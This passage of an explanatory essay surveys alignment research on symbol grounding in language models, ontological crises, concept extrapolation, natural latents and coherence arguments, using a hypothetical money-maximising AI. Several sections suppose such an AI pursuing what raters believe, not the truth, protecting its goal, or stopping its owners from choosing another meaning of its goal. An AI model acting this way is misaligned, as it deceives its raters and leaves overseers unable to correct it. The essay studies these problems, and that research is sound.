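They think the causal condition is easy to meet because people who dealt with the world wrote the text, so the world influenced what it says. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a language model is one more link in such a chain. For the selection condition, they rely mainly on the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. When human raters prefer accurate answers, this training strengthens patterns that help the model get facts right, and whether an answer is right depends on the world.

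Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed an internal record of which squares were empty and which held its own or its opponent's pieces. When Nanda and colleagues changed that record so that one of the opponent's pieces became the model's own, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect ordinary text to produce the same result only in limited areas.

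Grindrod objects that the later training is a fairly minor procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if meaning depended on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate, since many simple organisms have internal states that are about something. A reader of their 2026 summary of the paper raised a harder objection, that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and it isn't clear why that shouldn't give those states meaning too.

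Raters can reward only answers that seem accurate to them, so where they can't distinguish a true answer from a convincing false one, training strengthens whatever produces either. A pattern strengthened this way might have the function of tracking dollars, or of tracking what raters will believe about dollars. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept some inaccuracy, because in their view a symbol can have the function of tracking something in the world and sometimes fail at it. But a maximiser that pursued raters' beliefs would behave very differently from one that pursued dollars.

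Their theory also implies that two models can behave identically even if only one has internal states that refer to anything. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would refer to nothing, because those states have no history. If the two models ran identical trading agents, the agents would make identical trades. Predicting those trades requires knowing what is inside the model, and its history helps only as evidence of that.

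Harnad still thinks that language models' words aren't grounded. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he distinguishes a machine that can converse like a person from one that can also act on the things it talks about, as a robot could. He says language models pass the conversational test "by cheating", because they draw on a superhuman quantity of text from people whose own words are grounded. He was more puzzled than dismissive in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which denies that ChatGPT understands but adds that we don't know how it does what it does.

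Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. SayCan, for example, joins a language model to a robot, but the model learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so the robot doesn't help ground the model's words. They think training can strengthen grounding when it connects a model's internal states to the results of its actions. The two sides are closer to agreement about money, because a trading AI with a bank account acts on deposits through much the same software as a human treasurer and can learn from payments that fail. Harnad could still reply that the treasurer's understanding of "owe" and "buy" depends on years of dealing with people and things.

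*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a language model's words refer to things because the words in its training text have a history of people using them to refer. Koch similarly argues that a model can inherit the reference of names from that text, as Kripke thought people inherit it from earlier speakers. Rhee accepts this but finds it incomplete, because a historical chain does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. He proposes that reference consists of a profile of uses, distinctions and corrections, and that language models have at most a derivative form of it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks the debate starts in the wrong place by treating grounding as something that representations need to acquire. A cat tracking a mouse, for example, is in close contact with the world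 without using any language.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question with an audit, much as Armstrong did. The auditor first specifies the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances that the system ought to withstand and the range of situations to judge it against. The audit then asks several things:

- whether the machinery that links symbols to meanings is inside the agent and, for stronger claims, whether the agent acquired it by learning or evolution
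- whether individual symbols keep their meanings
- whether whole messages match what the speaker intended, and whether the agent's internal states exist because they led to success at the task
- whether small disturbances cause only small errors
- whether the agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts

They find that language models do fairly well at matching intended meanings and coping with disturbances in linguistic tasks. But because the models don't interact with the world, their internal states have not been selected for success at tasks in it. This view is stricter than that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who count the raters' preference for accurate answers as the right kind of selection. An AI that had learned from real trades would do better on this point. The auditor's list of disturbances would include counterfeits, but an AI could pass the whole audit and still be fooled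 by a type of counterfeit that wasn't on the list.

### Armstrong's forecast

Armstrong applied his account to the GPT models when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest, and thought their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. To write like a person, GPT might need a full understanding of physics, biology and other sciences, or it might need only a much simpler model of how people write. Its successes so far suggested to him that the simpler model was enough. While that kept working, nothing would push GPT towards the deeper understanding, and he doubted that training could reach it through gradual improvements even if it were better. He therefore expected GPT-type models to level off at or near the best human ability. To test this, he suggested giving GPT-3 all the physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it or a successor could come up with relativity. He would have been "extremely surprised,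 and mildly terrified" if one did.

In mathematics, AI has since solved problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medallists objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, but agreed that AI can now solve major ones.

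Armstrong's forecast of ability was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics, but it is harder to say which step of his reasoning failed. The models' symbols may be better grounded than he thought, or a system may not need grounded symbols to outdo people at mathematics. His argument also assumed no pressure towards a deeper model, and he listed reinforcement learning as one thing that could create such pressure. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, so the systems that solved these problems are not the pure text predictors he mainly had in mind.

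Mathematics is also a poor test of whether a symbol refers to something in the physical world. Harnad holds that all categories except formal ones are approximate, and a computer can check a proof without connecting any of its symbols to an object. No program can check in the same way whether a sum in an account is real money, because that depends on banks, courts and what other people will accept. Training could therefore make an AI extremely good at increasing the sum, and reward it for doing so even when the sum isn't real money.

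## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

An AI's symbol for money might track spendable dollars perfectly today and still fail later, because the AI keeps learning. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things and properties its world model uses to describe the world. If the agent adopts a better model with a different ontology, the things its utility function counts may be missing from the new model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. According to Pärnpuu, de Blanc was the first to define the problem.

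De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The new model doesn't provide the motion of atoms, which the utility function needs as input.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since a camera's signals are the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc rejected this because an agent may manipulate its own signals, as agents do with the delusion box.

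People have ontological crises too. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible and then loses her faith. She may well keep helping them for the sake of the common good. He adds that people usually have several reasons for what they do, so they often act the same way after losing one. An AI with a single utility function has no other reasons to keep acting as it did.

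### From four cells to five

De Blanc's solution is to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. A map, φ, matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

Here U₀ is the old utility function, s is a state in the new model, and φ(t | s) is the probability that the map matches s to the old state t.

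To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. If the two maps are good, one can translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc's program measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the two maps that minimise the total.

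He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program gives these results:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
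|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal was old cell 4, which the translation maps to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This case is easy because no other cell has the same sensor reading as the right end.

The last column shows what would happen with a different goal. Old cell 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 3 fits the first description and cell 4 fits the second. The map gives full value to cell 4, but a designer who picked the old cell because a safe stood two steps from the left-hand door would want cell 3. Cell 3's value of 0.496 is also arbitrary, because it comes from the near-symmetry of the two corridors and nothing in the original goal made cell 3 worth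 half as much as cell 4.

De Blanc also checked how much information survives a round trip through both maps and described the results as close to perfect. That is fair for the old cells, since even the middle ones come back as themselves about 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 27.6 per cent of the time. The method also depends on the search, which found several solutions that small changes could not improve. De Blanc called it "ad-hoc" and said that it covers only models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

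A money-making AI could easily meet a case like the middle cell, such as a bank account that still exists but has been frozen by a court. De Blanc's method might value each frozen dollar at 49.6 cents. The AI could plan with that figure, but the figure would reflect the structure of its old and new models of the world, not anything its designers had decided about frozen accounts.

### Diamonds without carbon atoms

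In his version of the problem, on the Arbital page *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems to need no interpretation, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an AI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, with carbon represented as "type 6". To measure diamond, its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Then the AI sees the results of quantum physics experiments. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The AI can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses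 allow an atom to have parts. The simplest explanation it can express is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. So it tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

An AI that could believe in quarks would do no better if its utility function returned zero for every universe made of them. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in such a universe. One plan would make a million diamonds there, and another would make a single diamond only if classical atoms are real. The first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.001, so the AI chooses the second. The AI keeps pursuing its goal, as the argument for the conditional claim predicts, but its designers get no diamonds.

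According to Arbital, an AI's goal is likely to run into problems well before the AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, in terms of wings when reasoning about aerodynamics and atoms when reasoning about chemistry. Even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could leave its utility function unable to identify them.

One suggested remedy, similar to Hibbard's matching of specifications to models, is for designers to write a program that looks for a structure, such as things that each contain six smaller things of one kind and have bonds to four similar things. The agent would rerun the program whenever its model changed. Another remedy is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If several things fit, the AI could ask its programmers, but it would then need to find "programmers" in the new model too.

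A commenter on the page argues that the problem arises only because of the toy example, since nobody would write a serious AI's goal by hand in terms of basic particles. The commenter adds that if an AI learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, it could use the same method to learn what a programmer is under a new physical theory. This is a strong objection to hand-written definitions, and modern systems do learn their concepts. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but considers this a strange way to attack it.

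Learning does not settle every case, however. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition of diamond did not mention neutrons, so it does not settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even when the facts about chimpanzees' brains are clear, people may still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

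Money is harder than diamond to locate in a new model of the world. When physicists found out what atoms were made of, they could say which arrangements of protons were carbon. But what counts as money depends on people and institutions, not on any arrangement of particles, so a program could not find it by searching a physical model for a particular structure. Money does have the advantage of appearing only in high-level descriptions, which new physics, such as the discovery of quarks, need not change. But a better model of banking or a new law could still split the concept. Pärnpuu distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in social context. Money is subject to both kinds of change, and diamond mostly to the first.

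### When the features of a concept come apart

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, think that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of features that usually occur together, and that nearly all concepts are therefore at risk of breaking down when those features separate. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest surgeons who stop a patient's heart to operate on it. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, calls such a breakdown "model splintering". The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

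Suppose the money-making AI has $1 million in a bank that fails. Insurance covers the first $250,000, and the AI expects to recover 60 per cent of the rest eventually. Before the failure, its legal claim on the bank, the money it could spend today and the money it would eventually get were all $1 million. Now they are different:

| What "dollars held" means | Value of the deposit | Sell the claim for $650,000 in cash? |
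|---|---|---|
| Legal claim on the bank | $1,000,000 | No |
| Money it can spend today | $0 | Yes |
| Money it expects to recover | $700,000 | No |

All three meanings fit everything that happened before the failure, so the AI cannot work out from its records which one to use. The main objection to concept extrapolation is that choosing among the possible extensions requires something besides the old data. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong accepted that there is sometimes one clear extrapolation and sometimes several. He also placed small changes of scene and complete changes of ontology on a single continuum.

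In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a video game. The player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

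Their own agent, ACE, also explored 50 levels of the new kind without reward, saving images from the first 50 steps. It compared these images with its training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. In one version, the agent maximised the average of the two. In the other, a person looked at an image illustrating each candidate and picked the coin, and the agent then trained on that candidate for another 100,000 steps.

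| Agent | What it pursued | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; it kept moving or jumping right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | The goal it had learned in training | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE | The average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE with human choice | The candidate the person picked | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent had learned to go right, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while ACE turned back for the coin. ACE recovered the intended goal as one of its two candidates, but a person made the final choice, and even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so others can't easily check how much the result depended on this particular game.

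The test also comes from the easy end of Armstrong's continuum. The new levels had the same coins, lava and monsters in different positions, and the person already knew which goal was right. When a bank fails, the AI's owners might not know which of the three meanings they had intended. A maximiser that had already settled on one meaning would also have a reason to stop its owners from choosing another. ACE avoided this problem because it had not yet settled on a goal when the person chose.

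Changes of ontology are harder to describe precisely. In slides on his mathematical framework for model splintering, Armstrong said that the framework does not make the transition from one model to another easy to understand.

Some more recent agents build their own picture of an unfamiliar world. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one designed for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out how a new environment behaves and what the goal is. The agent keeps a written account of the objects it has found, with their types, properties and relations, alongside a list of candidate goals. It also writes programs to predict what its actions will do and what will earn a reward. But ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether goals survive an ontological crisis, because the environment determines the goal and the agent starts without knowing it. A test of that would give an agent a goal first, make it replace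 its ontology and then measure whether it still pursued the same thing.

### Concepts that different minds share

The same difficulty arises when one mind tries to serve another. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as other people's happiness. He calls these "latent variables" in a person's model of the world. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, and may never find out. They want the friend to be happy, whatever they themselves come to believe.

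Some of these variables may not correspond to anything. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do. Its predictions will be poor if it uses the person's model of the world, but its own model may not contain the things the person cares about. A reviewer of the post, evidently the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, noted that this is very similar to de Blanc's problem, except that the translation is between two minds rather than between two stages of one mind.

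The reviewer suggested a way to avoid having to translate an agent's goal after its picture of the world changes. Its designers would write the utility function over a loose model that leaves much of the world's behaviour open. Every detailed hypothesis the agent could consider would come with a map to the loose model, so the utility function would apply to it from the start. This would work for any discovery that fits the loose model. But that model can never change, so a world that did not fit it could leave the agent with the same problem as the AI that believed only in classical atoms.

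Wentworth hopes that many concepts will carry over without such precautions because they reflect real patterns. Even an alien could notice that studying one tree tells you about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about which concepts are sure to carry over. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

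- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough by itself to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any moderately large region reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about a distant one.

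The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's variable must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a natural latent consists entirely of shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be certain only if each of them determines hers, which is the redundancy condition.

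The theorem also holds approximately, with the error measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss). In a worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and records the winner of each batch, meaning the side that came up more often. Knowing the second winner leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first winner, on average. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of perfectly fair, where both sides are almost equally likely to win, so a translation that is excellent on average can still be nearly useless in a few cases.

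For a money-making AI, X₁ could be the bank's record and X₂ a supplier's response to a payment. The concept might be whether the AI can pay a $1,000 bill. If the record is wrong one time in a hundred, it leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the concept is close to natural. If the banking system breaks down and the record is right only half the time, it can leave a full bit. In that case, the record gives no information about whether the AI can pay, and the guarantee is useless. A concept that is natural in the economy where an AI learned it can therefore stop being natural in a later one.

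Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that minds often share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But they acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Their theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and an agent usually replaces a model because its predictions were wrong. The theorem can still apply if the old model was wrong only about distant stars, but it may not if the model was wrong about banks. Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't provide it or ensure that the agent's utility function uses it. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises work in this area for having too few concrete examples and tying the mathematics to them too loosely.

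### Goals about events and goals about computations

Abram Demski would avoid part of the problem by not defining utility over complete descriptions of the world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he criticises the view that a rational agent's utility function takes the full physical state of the universe as its input. Such an agent has to work out from particles whether anyone is happy or has any money, so every change in its theory of physics threatens its goal. Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events, including high-level ones such as "the supplier accepts my payment".

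The values have to fit together. For two events, A and B, that cannot both happen:

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

This suits money well, since an AI could value payments and balances without expressing them in terms of particles. But the rule does not determine how to value cases the AI has newly learned to distinguish. Suppose the AI values the event "my bank fails" at 200. It then learns of two equally likely kinds of failure, one where the government rescues depositors and one where it doesn't. If the overall value stays at 200, the rule allows the new values to be 300 and 100, or 400 and 0, since both pairs average 200.

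A reviewer raised a more general form of this objection. The framework offers only a hint of a solution, the reviewer wrote, until someone explains what language describes the events and how an agent should revise the values it assigns to them as it learns. Demski hoped that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that an agent cannot yet prove or disprove, would provide this explanation, but the reviewer thought he had not shown that it would.

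Demski's other argument concerns goals that no program can calculate from a complete history. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that checked an endless history day by day would never finish if the button was never pressed. Demski says the agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update over time. The reviewer replied that this probability can be impossible to calculate too, for example when the press depends on whether a randomly chosen program ever halts.

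Kosoy's own theory keeps the utility function but makes it depend on which computations the universe is running. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes agents whose hypotheses cover both physical states and computations. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent can use a whole set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian would use one. Each hypothesis can have its own physical ontology, and an operation called the "bridge transform" works out, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. Because the agent's utility depends on those computations, it can switch from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields without losing its goal. Among these proposals, this is the most complete answer to a change in the agent's fundamental physics.

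Infra-Bayesian physicalism imposes a severe restriction, the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. If suffering is a computation, an agent that follows this principle could not regard suffering as bad in itself, though people clearly do. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". A goal of maximising net wealth might also conflict with the principle, if a debt counted as an extra computation that lowered the total. The designers would also have to define which computations amount to someone having money, because the theory does not.

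### Ants and astronauts

All these proposals aim to extend an old concept to a new situation. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks whether a correct extension always exists. He imagines worlds in which ants have somehow made humans pursue the ants' interests, as the ants conceive of them, and writes seven short memoirs by people in those worlds.

In one scenario, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and can do nothing when colonies start dying. In another, people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. In a third, people may only give the ants information, and they cannot explain an infection to them. In a fourth, people treat the ant hill as sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, but never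 take ants into space because that would alter the hills.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that could understand this option would have to be different from actual ants.

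The people with the sacred ant hill have frozen the old concept, much as a designer might freeze the prices of goods on the day a money-making AI starts work. This rules out improvements that the ants might have welcomed. The Council is trying to extrapolate from the ants' concepts, so it has to supply answers that those concepts do not contain.

The analogy may exaggerate the gap between people and advanced AI. People have language and science, and with an AI's help they might understand options they couldn't have thought of themselves. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but sees no reason to be confident, since people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work. Questions about money may stop having settled answers long before people face options they can't understand. When Guala and colleagues asked people about a dollar bill in a society that no longer used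 dollars, large groups gave opposite answers.

Failing to find the right extension is different from there being no right extension. If every competent judge would agree that a frozen account is worth what the owner will eventually recover, an AI that counts its face value has made a mistake. The AI's concept was not well-grounded, because it stopped referring to the intended thing. This case does not refute the conditional claim, because the claim's condition was false. Better training, or a person choosing between two pictures, might have prevented the mistake.

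If there is no right extension, training could not have supplied one. The AI may still maximise something, but what it maximises will depend on how its translation method happens to fill the gap, as with the 0.496 in de Blanc's corridor. Its makers could have it defer to whatever people later decide to call money, but then it would have a reason to influence their decision. Arbital proposes that an agent should treat the boundaries of its categories as historical facts that it cannot change. That would remove the incentive, but the historical facts may not settle what counts as money either.

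Even then, we can use the argument that the agent will persist to predict part of what it does. Suppose two things have replaced the dollar. People buy goods with credits, which expire after a month, and they store wealth in bonds, which no shop accepts. The dollar served both purposes, so neither is clearly its successor.

| Plan | Credits gained | Bonds gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
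| C | 9 | 1 |

An AI that counts credits, bonds or any mixture of the two as dollars will prefer plan A to plan B. It will choose plan C if it counts only credits, and plan A if it counts only bonds. Someone who knew only that the AI was built to maximise dollars could predict that it would reject B, but not whether it would choose A or C.

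## Whether an advanced AI would have one fixed utility function

The prediction that an AI will reject plan B and the argument that it would keep pursuing dollars in an unfamiliar future both assume that the AI is maximising something. Nobody writes a utility function into today's large language models, and an advanced AI might not have one either. The usual reason for expecting one anyway is coherence. An agent with inconsistent preferences will throw away things it values, and a very capable agent would stop doing that.

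### The money pump

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the argument with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores fits these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself. The customer has a mushroom slice and a dollar, and will pay one cent each time to swap their slice for one they prefer.

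| Swap | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.97 |

The customer has the same slice and three cents less. After 33 rounds they would have one cent left. Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, which is enough to leave the customer worse off. He calls this a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy, here keeping the first slice, does strictly better.

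Inconsistent exchange rates cause the same kind of loss. In another of his examples, a trader with eight apples and one orange swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange. To avoid such losses, she has to trade at consistent rates, which amount to a single scale of value. Similar arguments about gambles lead to the expected utility formula, but none of these arguments determine what the agent values.

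Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But we probably wouldn't notice any remaining inconsistencies in a machine much smarter than us, so he thinks it may make sense for us to treat it as consistent.

### What coherence leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that every agent maximises some utility function, whatever it does. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then define:

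U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score higher. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises its own utility function. Adam Bales, the philosopher who examined the exploitation argument, applies the same reasoning to a money pump. The pizza customer might value pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that, and consider three cents a fair price for the sequence.

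An AI can be coherent without wanting dollars or anything else in the world. The persistence argument needs a function that scores states of the world, for example by how many dollars the agent holds. Shah's function scores the agent's own actions, so it gives the twitching robot no reason to gather resources or protect a goal.

Most defenders of the coherence argument accept the mathematics but say they never needed the stronger claim. They say that coherence describes how an agent will behave if it cares about outcomes, and that training gives us reason to expect it to care. Reinforcement learning grades a program on its results, so it would weed out one that wasted effort going in circles, even if going in circles maximised some strange utility function. Shah doesn't object to arguments of this kind, only to the idea that a theorem makes them unnecessary. The defenders' reply is fairly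 strong for a money-making AI, since its owners would probably train it on profits. But that training could also produce a collection of habits that usually earn money, and those habits might not work in a new economy.

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who posts as EJT, denies that the supposed theorems exist. People most often cite one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they meet four conditions. Their theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of the four conditions.

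Thornley focuses on the completeness condition, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This person has a gap in their preferences, because if they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

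Suppose a person has no preference between an album and an egg, even when a dollar is added to the egg. This gap in their preferences seems to allow a money pump. They start with the egg and the dollar, swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the person keeps the album because they have already given up the egg and the dollar. An agent that can plan ahead and knows which trades are coming can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences, even though it has no single utility function.

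Such an agent would still reject a new goal that cost it dollars and brought it nothing in return. But if it had a preference gap between earning more money and having its makers' approval, it might let them change its goal. We couldn't tell from the persistence argument whether it would.

Bales doubts that a capable AI would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. A money pump works only if somebody knows about the AI's circular preferences, owns the right goods and wants to exploit them. Fraudsters have easier methods, such as giving false information, which work just as well on a perfect expected utility maximiser. Becoming consistent would also take effort that the AI could spend on understanding markets.

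His best example is a company board with three directors. One ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each director is consistent, but by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote even though companies compete hard, so presumably the losses from such circular preferences are small or the benefits of voting are larger.

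Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation might still push an advanced AI towards behaving like a maximiser, mainly in situations it often faces or where someone is likely to exploit it. This claim is more believable than the original but less useful here, because the persistence argument is about unfamiliar futures, where that pressure has had the least chance to shape the AI's behaviour.

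### One stable design among several

The blogger nostalgebraist asked in 2022 why an AI would have a fixed goal governing all its reasoning, a design he called a "wrapper-mind". A capable AI has to be good at pursuing subgoals, such as winning a negotiation, and at judging when to drop them. People manage both without a fixed final goal, and he saw no reason adding one would make an AI more capable. The argument that an agent will protect its goal assumes the agent already judges everything by one goal, which is what he was questioning.

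Anna Salamon took up a similar question around the start of 2025 in a LessWrong post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) She suspects that several simple designs for a mind each tend to reinforce themselves for a while. Her tentative example is an economy, which grows more powerful without having a fixed utility function. An economy also breaks independence, the condition that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options shouldn't change which is better. Suppose half an economy's wealth belongs to people who fear floods. Once a flood becomes possible, they spend heavily to prepare for it. If the year turns out dry, they are poorer and have less influence over what the economy produces, so the chance of a flood has changed what it produces in dry years.

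Salamon admits that she can't explain how an economy would protect itself from invaders and thieves, or how a maximiser would stop parts of its own processor from taking up new goals.

Among those who replied, Oliver Habryka thought the standard arguments held up well. He doesn't know what his own utility function is, but he still won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and back. Steven Byrnes thought the important question was whether a mind cares about the future. He expects any smart mind to care about it to some extent, but it could also care about following norms or being honest, and those concerns could last for the same reason a desire for money could. Byrnes warned that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents with scruples. Salamon wasn't sure even of that. An agent that wanted only to map one branch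 of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take too many resources.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, with the options in both orders. They then fitted an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to each outcome, so that

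P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73 per cent of the time.

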